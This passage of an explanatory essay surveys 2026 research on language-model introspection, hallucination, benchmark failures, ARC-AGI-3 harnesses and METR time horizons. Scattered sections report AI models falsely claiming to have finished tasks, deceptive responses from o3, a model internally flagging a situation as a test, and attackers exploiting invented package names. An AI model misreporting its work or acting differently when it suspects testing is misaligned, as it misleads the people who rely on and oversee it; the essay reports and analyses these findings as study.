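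Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two abilities in two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They left incoherent replies out of their rates:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
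| False claims with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Even at Qwen's best layer, almost one in three "no" answers would be wrong if half the trials contained an injection.

When the models named the wrong concept, they usually gave a common, concrete word. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of these cases. If it had partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such pattern.

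Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped the injection before Qwen's reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Qwen's correct names for the concept also came later than its wrong ones. With injections at one layer, the right word appeared about 43 words into the reply on average, and a wrong guess after about 12. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers guessed at their reasons.

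Lederman and Mahowald's controls also gave reasons for caution. At many layers, the altered models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had, so Lederman and Mahowald relied on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

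Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, argue that a model can recover some of the content as well. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a Qwen-32B model's context and asked about it afterwards. At first the model reported only 0.3% of the injections. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its choice among the nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.2 or so, which is much better than chance but far from reliable. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may have made the right word more likely without the model recognising where it came from.

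### How a network detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, detects injected vectors. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a wholly independent check on his work. The researchers found a two-stage circuit. One group of features, which they call gates, normally promotes the answer "No". Another group, in earlier layers, responds to injected vectors and suppresses the gates, which makes the model more likely to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different features in the earlier layers, but these features act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the network, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found from behaviour alone.

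This kind of detection came from post-training. Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time when there was one and 42% of the time when there wasn't. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which developers show the model two replies to the same request and train it towards the better one and away from the worse one. Training on the better replies alone did not produce the ability. Nobody had designed either method to teach introspection.

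Developers may also have trained models not to report what they detect. Macar and colleagues suspected that training Gemma to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore also weak evidence, because it partly depends on how post-training affected the model's readiness to say yes.

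### Introspection or anomaly detection?

The circuit in Gemma might respond to anything unusual, including an oddity in the text, and not specifically to changes in the model's internal activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's two. Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, while the new trials tampered with the prompt but not with the internal activity. A model that monitors its own states should be able to tell a tampered prompt from an injection, but the three open-weight models tested could not do so reliably.

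Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers calculate from the models' own internal activity. A simple program that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well. Those experiments therefore fail the outside-observer condition, which concept injection meets because the text is the same with or without an injection.

They also argue that introspection requires more than privileged access. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it uses its internal activity, as it does for everything, but nobody calls this introspection. Strong introspection would require a second process that takes the first as its subject and can fail separately, for example by doubting a correct answer. This standard is demanding, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers accept a weaker one, on which people know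 their own minds by ordinary inference. But a model that can't distinguish a strange thought from a strange sentence lacks part of what most people mean by introspection.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight smaller models to report changes to their internal states. He altered one component of a model while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked it whether anything had changed. He asked the same question after sham runs, in which he had altered nothing. He measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a real change gets a higher detection score than a sham one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007.

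The models' internal activity nevertheless contained the information. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe reading that activity detected changes with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model he trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 of them and all 100 sham runs. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence after a real change. Ferrara concludes that the models fail at putting the internal state into words.

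Ferrara's result shows that the ability is not a general property of language models, but it does not refute Lindsey's result. Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion weights, while the larger of Lederman and Mahowald's two models had 405 billion, and he altered different things.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested how hard it is to locate a disturbance in a model's internal activity. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity on one of them, and asked which it was. Early in pretraining, a probe could find the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

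Disturbing a sentence therefore leaves an easily detected trace, and a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect its own computation more generally. The 89.6% accuracy also came from the most favourable setting, a strong disturbance in the first layer. Activity there represents little beyond the word itself, so the change may have resembled a garbled word more than a strange thought. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 6 instead, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

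Some models, especially large ones, can notice some artificial disturbances to their internal states, with few false alarms under good conditions. They can identify the disturbances less often than they notice them. The experiments have not established that the models do this by monitoring their own states, or that they could report on the ordinary reasoning behind an answer. Ordinary use, such as a nurse asking for a dose, involves no injected disturbance. Knowing when such an answer is wrong is a separate ability, and a model might have it without being able to detect injections.

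### Looking for the cause of a report

Models can be trained to report their internal states accurately, but accuracy doesn't rule out causal bypassing, in which a report doesn't fully depend on the state it describes. Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report low-level signals in their own networks, such as the activity of a single neuron. Ordinary training made the reports accurate, but when the researchers changed a signal directly, the reports didn't properly reflect the change. The models had relied partly on other information that usually accompanied the signal. Training that included direct changes to the signals reduced the problem.

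Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a sign of a genuine report inside the network. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, each with hidden preferences. For instance, the model might choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, whose preferences give each machine a score:

score = *p*₁ × noise + *p*₂ × price + three more terms like these

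The numbers *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training examples showed only which machine Samsa chose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the numbers, then compared its answers with the numbers that best fit its actual choices.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its statements about those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe the preferences. Over the same period, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use it.

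The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one made accurate statements. The researchers measured which parts of each network mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Measuring this overlap offers a way to assess a model's report without already knowing whether it is true.

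These reports are less clearly about the *self*. The model described what Gregor Samsa would want, so one could say that it had learned facts about a character and used them in both its description and its choices. But it never saw those facts stated, and the description drew on some of the same machinery as the choices, which a bypassed report would not do.

### A workspace of unspoken words

If models can report some of their internal states but not others, the two kinds of state may differ in some way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed to have found such a difference. They started from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and we become aware of something when it enters a small shared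 workspace that the other processes can use.

To look for something similar in Claude, they measured which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. They nudged the activity at one layer, calculated how the nudge would change the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the activity and *W* the step that turns the final layer into scores for words, then:

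word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out concepts the model is generally ready to put into words, not just the word it is about to write.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the method found "halfway" and "done" in the model's internal activity, though neither word was in the request or the reply. In other tests, the method found "fake" when the model was apparently treating a situation as a test, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought the researchers had told it not to have.

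They call this set of representations the J-space. It holds only a small part of the network's activity at any time. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, so the J-space contributes to that reasoning rather than just reflecting work done elsewhere in the network. Claude may have misdescribed its own addition partly because the rough estimate and the rule about last digits run outside the J-space, where the model cannot report them. Researchers could test this guess by looking for those features in the J-space.

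The resemblance to the brain is only partial. In the theory, processes compete to enter the workspace, which sends information back to them through repeated loops. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processes in Claude, and information passes through the network once for each token, without looping back. Their method works properly only for concepts that a single token can express. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned Lindsey about the findings over several rounds before publication. They note in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the paper changed partly in response.

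Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, in which there is something it feels like to have it. The J-space is evidence of something like access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, points out that the work demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. How to interpret the finding depends on which theory of consciousness one already holds. Someone who thinks a workspace of the right kind is enough for consciousness may take the finding seriously, but those who consider the loops essential can accept every measurement and still deny that Claude is conscious.

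## Which failures persist, and which have gone?

People who doubt that language models understand anything often point to a mistake, such as an invented court case or a wrong count of the letters in a word. These examples circulate for years after newer models have replaced the ones that made them. Even a current model's mistake can have several causes. The model may not understand the subject, or it may understand the subject but lack a particular fact. Its training may have rewarded a bad habit. The test may also be at fault, for example if it has no correct answer or takes away something the model normally relies on.

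The table lists the failures critics cite most, ordered from those that have shrunk the most to those whose current status is unclear.

| Failure | When shown | On which models | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters in a word | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably |
| Failing at unfamiliar games | 2026 | GPT-5.5 (0.4%), GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, or 99.9% when it keeps its earlier reasoning |
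| Describing images that are not there | 2025 | o3 (86.7% of the time) | GPT-5: 9% |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | 2025 | 36 of 40 models gave no more right answers than wrong ones | Much rarer in the best models, still common in others |
| Inventing software packages | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%) and others | 3.63% to 5.02% in five newer models |
| Learning nothing lasting from use | Always | All models with fixed weights | Saved notes help, but the weights stay the same |
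| Being misled by irrelevant details in sums | 2024 | Most models of the time | Unclear for 2026 models |
| Failing to reverse a learned fact | 2023 | GPT-4 and earlier models | No difficulty if the fact is in the prompt; otherwise unclear |
| Collapsing on long puzzles | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Disputed; newer models can write programs to solve puzzles |

### Why a base model invents facts

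In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that such errors follow from ordinary statistics.

Spelling has patterns, so a network trained on enough text can spell words correctly in new sentences. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so a network can learn it only if the training text contains it.

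Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what a sample has missed, and it can be used to estimate how often a base model will be asked about a birthday it has never seen. Suppose the model's training text contains millions of statements about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a one in five chance that the rest of the text didn't mention that birthday. A new question from the same source should therefore concern an unseen birthday about one time in five. The model can then only guess, and it will almost always be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

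Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate. If *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *E* the number of possible wrong answers and *N* the number of statements, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If *s* is 0.2 and there are 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the second and third terms subtract only about 0.02. If δ is also zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

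The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a base model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often they occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

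A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly, so its δ would be large. People rarely write "I don't know when she was born" in an obituary, so a base model that imitates obituaries will state a date about as often as they do, whether or not it has seen the correct date. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the limit that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

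The new paper also shows that the problem extends beyond birthdays. If a base model is used to judge statements, half of them true and half false, its error rate when writing its own statements must be at least about twice its error rate when judging. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore get at least about 20% of what it writes wrong. Producing a correct answer is thus at least as hard as recognising one, and anything that causes bad judgements, such as errors in the training text, also causes false statements.

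Not knowing a stranger's birthday doesn't show a lack of understanding, since a historian who had never read the obituary wouldn't know it either. The more serious criticism is that the chatbot, unlike the historian, doesn't say that it doesn't know.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it.

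Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60, though it has also made 36 false statements. A company that wants to top the ranking has a reason to prefer the second model.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If it should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that has probability *p* of being right can then expect this score from answering:

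*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The expected score for answering is zero when *p* is 0.75, the same as for "I don't know". At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. Under this rule the honest model still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 64 − 108, or −44.

Kalai and colleagues did not test this argument about incentives by training a model under the new rule, but they do reprint a result from OpenAI that fits it. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities were therefore a fairly good guide to when it was likely to be wrong, and later training made them less reliable.

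OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is compatible with the proof, which applies to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else. However, such a system would be of little use to most people. The practical aim is a model that declines when it should and answers otherwise. Web search alone doesn't achieve this, because the model must still decide what to do when the search finds nothing.

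### How often current models guess wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test in which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. Scores run from −100 to 100. In Kalai's terms, answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later reported scores on the original questions of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and then 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

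Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but scored only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's results imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Which model looks better depends on the price of a mistake:

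| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if a mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 44 |

Neither model's instructions included the last rule's penalty, and Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if they had. But someone who can't check the answers would probably do better with Carbon.

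Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets eight wrong and declines two has a rate of 80%. The lowest rate in the October version was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. On the older questions, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can answer relatively few questions correctly, so it probably got this rate by declining most of them. A low rate is therefore useful only when accuracy is also high.

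The definition also helps explain why reports about GPT-6 Astra seem to disagree. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the rate on Artificial Analysis' test fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra. On OpenAI's own test, it fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page changed Astra's figure from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said that most such results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Both tests show a large improvement, but neither measures the chance that an ordinary answer is false.

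Some kinds of fabrication have hardly declined. Programmers often build on packages, pieces of code that others have published, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on almost 40,000 requests each. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, was 3.59%. The five did not include the most powerful models of late 2026, which may do better. An agent could avoid most of these errors by looking up each name before using it, so the failure persists partly because nobody has made the models check.

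A model may also make a mistake even when it has the information it needs to avoid it. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six open-weight models about things that do not exist. The models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, usually because they explained it as though it were real. This resembles the Potemkin experiment, in which a model broke a rhyme scheme and then noticed the mistake. Training on questions and answers has probably taught the models that someone who asks for a meaning expects one.

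The rates in that study ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, but the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer rather than an ability to tell what they knew.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent with poor error awareness may report that a job is done when it isn't. In its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because training can reward them for it. To test for a related behavior, the company removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of conversations typical of ordinary use, OpenAI judged that 4.8% of o3's responses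 and 2.1% of GPT-5's were deceptive in some way.

These are the company's own figures, and they are more than a year old. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that current systems still sometimes misrepresented their own work.

Kalai's explanation of why models guess applies here too. If a grader reads only an agent's final report and cannot see that a step is missing, "I have run all the tests" will score at least as well as "I could not run the last two". The same penalty rule also gives a sensible standard for agents. Suppose a correct report saves a manager an hour of checking, but a false one leaves her with three hours of repairs. The agent should then say that it has finished only if it is more than 75% sure.

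A false report does not show that an agent doesn't understand its work. An employee might report that every test passed to hide failures they know about, or because they believe it, perhaps having misunderstood the job. A manager would have to treat these two cases very differently. To tell them apart in a model, researchers could ask it directly about the missing step, as *PhantomBench* asked whether a concept existed. If the model says it skipped the step, it had the information, and the fault was in what training taught it to report.

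### Small changes to a familiar question

The word "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but when Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three, and other models gave answers as high as seven. Critics have emphasized such mistakes because any child who can spell can count letters.

The model receives the word as tokens, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. To count the letters, it needs to have learned how each token is spelled and to combine those spellings. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The failure came from how the model received the word and from answering without written steps, so it is poor evidence about whether the model knows what counting is.

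*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is harder to dismiss. The researchers turned arithmetic problems from a school-level benchmark into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the method. Models' scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One problem asks how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentions that "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five. Such additions reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

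This was good evidence that many models of the time relied on superficial cues. Almost every number in a school problem matters, so a model can do well by using them all. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview, lost far less accuracy than the weakest, which suggests that better training reduces the problem.

A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis clearly does more than find a use for every number in a problem. It might still fail the kiwi problem, since models can solve very hard problems and fail at easy ones. A repeat of the study would need new problems, because the kiwi problem is now famous and probably in the training data.

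Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, a failure known as the "reversal curse". Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and found that the models could not then say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

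When the researchers put such a fact in the prompt instead, models could easily reverse it. So the models did understand that if Hawthorne composed the piece, its composer was Hawthorne. Training had made "*Abyssal Melodies*" more likely after "Uriah Hawthorne" without making "Hawthorne" more likely after the title. People have a milder version of this problem. They struggle to say the alphabet backwards, for example, but someone who learns who composed a piece can usually name the composer from the piece or the piece from the composer, so the comparison only partly excuses the models. The failure is a defect in how models learn from text, not in how they reason about what is in the prompt.

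### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another team at Apple, led by Parshin Shojaee, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

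The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers took these results as proof that reasoning models don't really reason.

One reply concerned the length of the answers, since the models had to write out every move. At seven tokens a move, fifteen discs would need about 230,000 tokens, but Claude's limit in the study was 64,000, so the largest puzzles were an unfair test. However, the final list of moves for ten discs would need only about 7,000 tokens, and the models were failing there too.

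Small slips could explain part of that failure. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle with seven discs, which takes 127 moves, about 28% of the time. It will solve it with eight discs about 8% of the time and with ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though its reliability on each move hasn't changed. A person working without pencil and paper would probably do no better.

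This doesn't explain everything either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, while large versions of the river puzzle are rare. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered more than length, which supports the critics who say that models do worse on problems further from their training data.

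The study also included versions of the river puzzle that have no solution. In this puzzle, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. In those cases, a correct answer of "impossible" would have counted as a failure.

Alex Lawsen, who wrote a widely shared reply with Claude's help, asked models for a short program that would print the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs, and they could write one. His paper contained errors, and he later said it had begun as a joke. Critics could also answer that both the puzzle and the program are in textbooks.

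That answer is less convincing for newer models. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testers let Astra write and run code while it played games it had to work out for itself. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to get through, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. No textbook contains a solution to that game. Astra relied on its tools for this result, which doesn't show that it could write out a thousand moves without a mistake. But someone who can write a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle usually understands how the puzzle works.

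### Games that nobody has explained

The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He wanted to measure this because a system can do well on most exams by having seen similar questions before. In the first version, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles. In December 2024, a version of o3 solved 87.5%, using a very large amount of computing power.

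The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the number people needed, not just on the share of games completed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the published games.

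Language models did badly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two ways on unpublished games. It scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The difference was in the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its recent moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

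OpenAI ran the same network, Sol, in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long (compaction). Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize used a similar harness for Astra's 99.9% score. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when it did no reasoning before answering. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% with the most reasoning, 35.2% with none, and 17.5% with a little. A little reasoning may have done worse than none because each new attempt to make sense of the game could contradict the last.

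Press reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published this misleading comparison itself, points out that the scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new model, and the rest came from giving it memory.

It is debatable which harness gives the fairer test. The standard harness erases a model's thoughts after each move, while human players kept theirs, so Sol's score of 7.8% greatly understated what it could learn. But the standard harness also treats every company's model alike and lets each one decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions, and good enough notes could make up for the lost thoughts. Astra's 62.7% shows that it has become much better at keeping such notes but still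 leaves out some of what it needs.

Astra's notes are good evidence that it understands the games. It invented a compact notation for each object's position, the rules and the moves it planned. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which listed three changes to make in order. The standard harness deleted nearly everything else, so Astra had to rely on these notes to continue a plan.

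With the better harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, because a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game. The result removes one of the best reasons for saying that language models can't learn anything new. It doesn't extend to every new situation, because in these games the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

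### Learning that does not last

Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so if someone deletes its notes on a game, it will be a complete beginner the next time it plays that game.

Developers can deal with much of this by having the model save notes. Suppose a hospital replaces its paracetamol syrup with one that contains 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, so the child who needed 7.5 millilitres of the old syrup now needs 3.6. If the hospital's software adds a sentence about the new syrup at the start of every conversation, the chatbot can use that fact immediately. It can also reason from it in both directions, which Berglund's models could not do with facts they had learned in training.

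Notes have their own failures. The software may not supply the relevant note, and an incorrect note can cause errors in every later conversation. A long history has to be summarized, and the summary may leave out a detail that later matters. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. An experienced nurse can often see that a child is seriously ill before she can say why, and a beginner will not learn to do this from a page of advice.

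Further training can build skills of this kind because it adjusts the network. But it needs many examples, so one correction from a nurse is rarely enough. Training on something new can also make a network worse at what it already does well. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and others in which training on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. And if the reversal curse still applies, a model may learn that A is B without learning that B is A.

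Companies also have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed instead of retraining it on everything users tell it. Some users are wrong, some want to do harm, and a rule that suits one hospital may be dangerous in another. This is part of the reason chatbots don't learn from use.

None of this shows that a model lacks understanding while it is working. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still follow a conversation and do crossword puzzles. But he could not have built up knowledge of a new job over several years, as most experts do. A model that relies on notes can build up such knowledge only to the extent that the model or someone else has put it into words.

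## Do test scores carry over to real work?

New employees spend weeks learning things nobody has written down, such as which part of the software breaks easily and how quickly the boss expects work to be done. Most AI benchmarks don't test this kind of learning, because they give every model complete instructions and check the result automatically. A high score therefore shows what a model can do once somebody has turned the work into a well-defined problem. People disagree about how well it predicts performance in an ordinary job, and much of the disagreement concerns one measure, METR's *time horizon*.

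### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

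METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

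METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 23% of the time on eight-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

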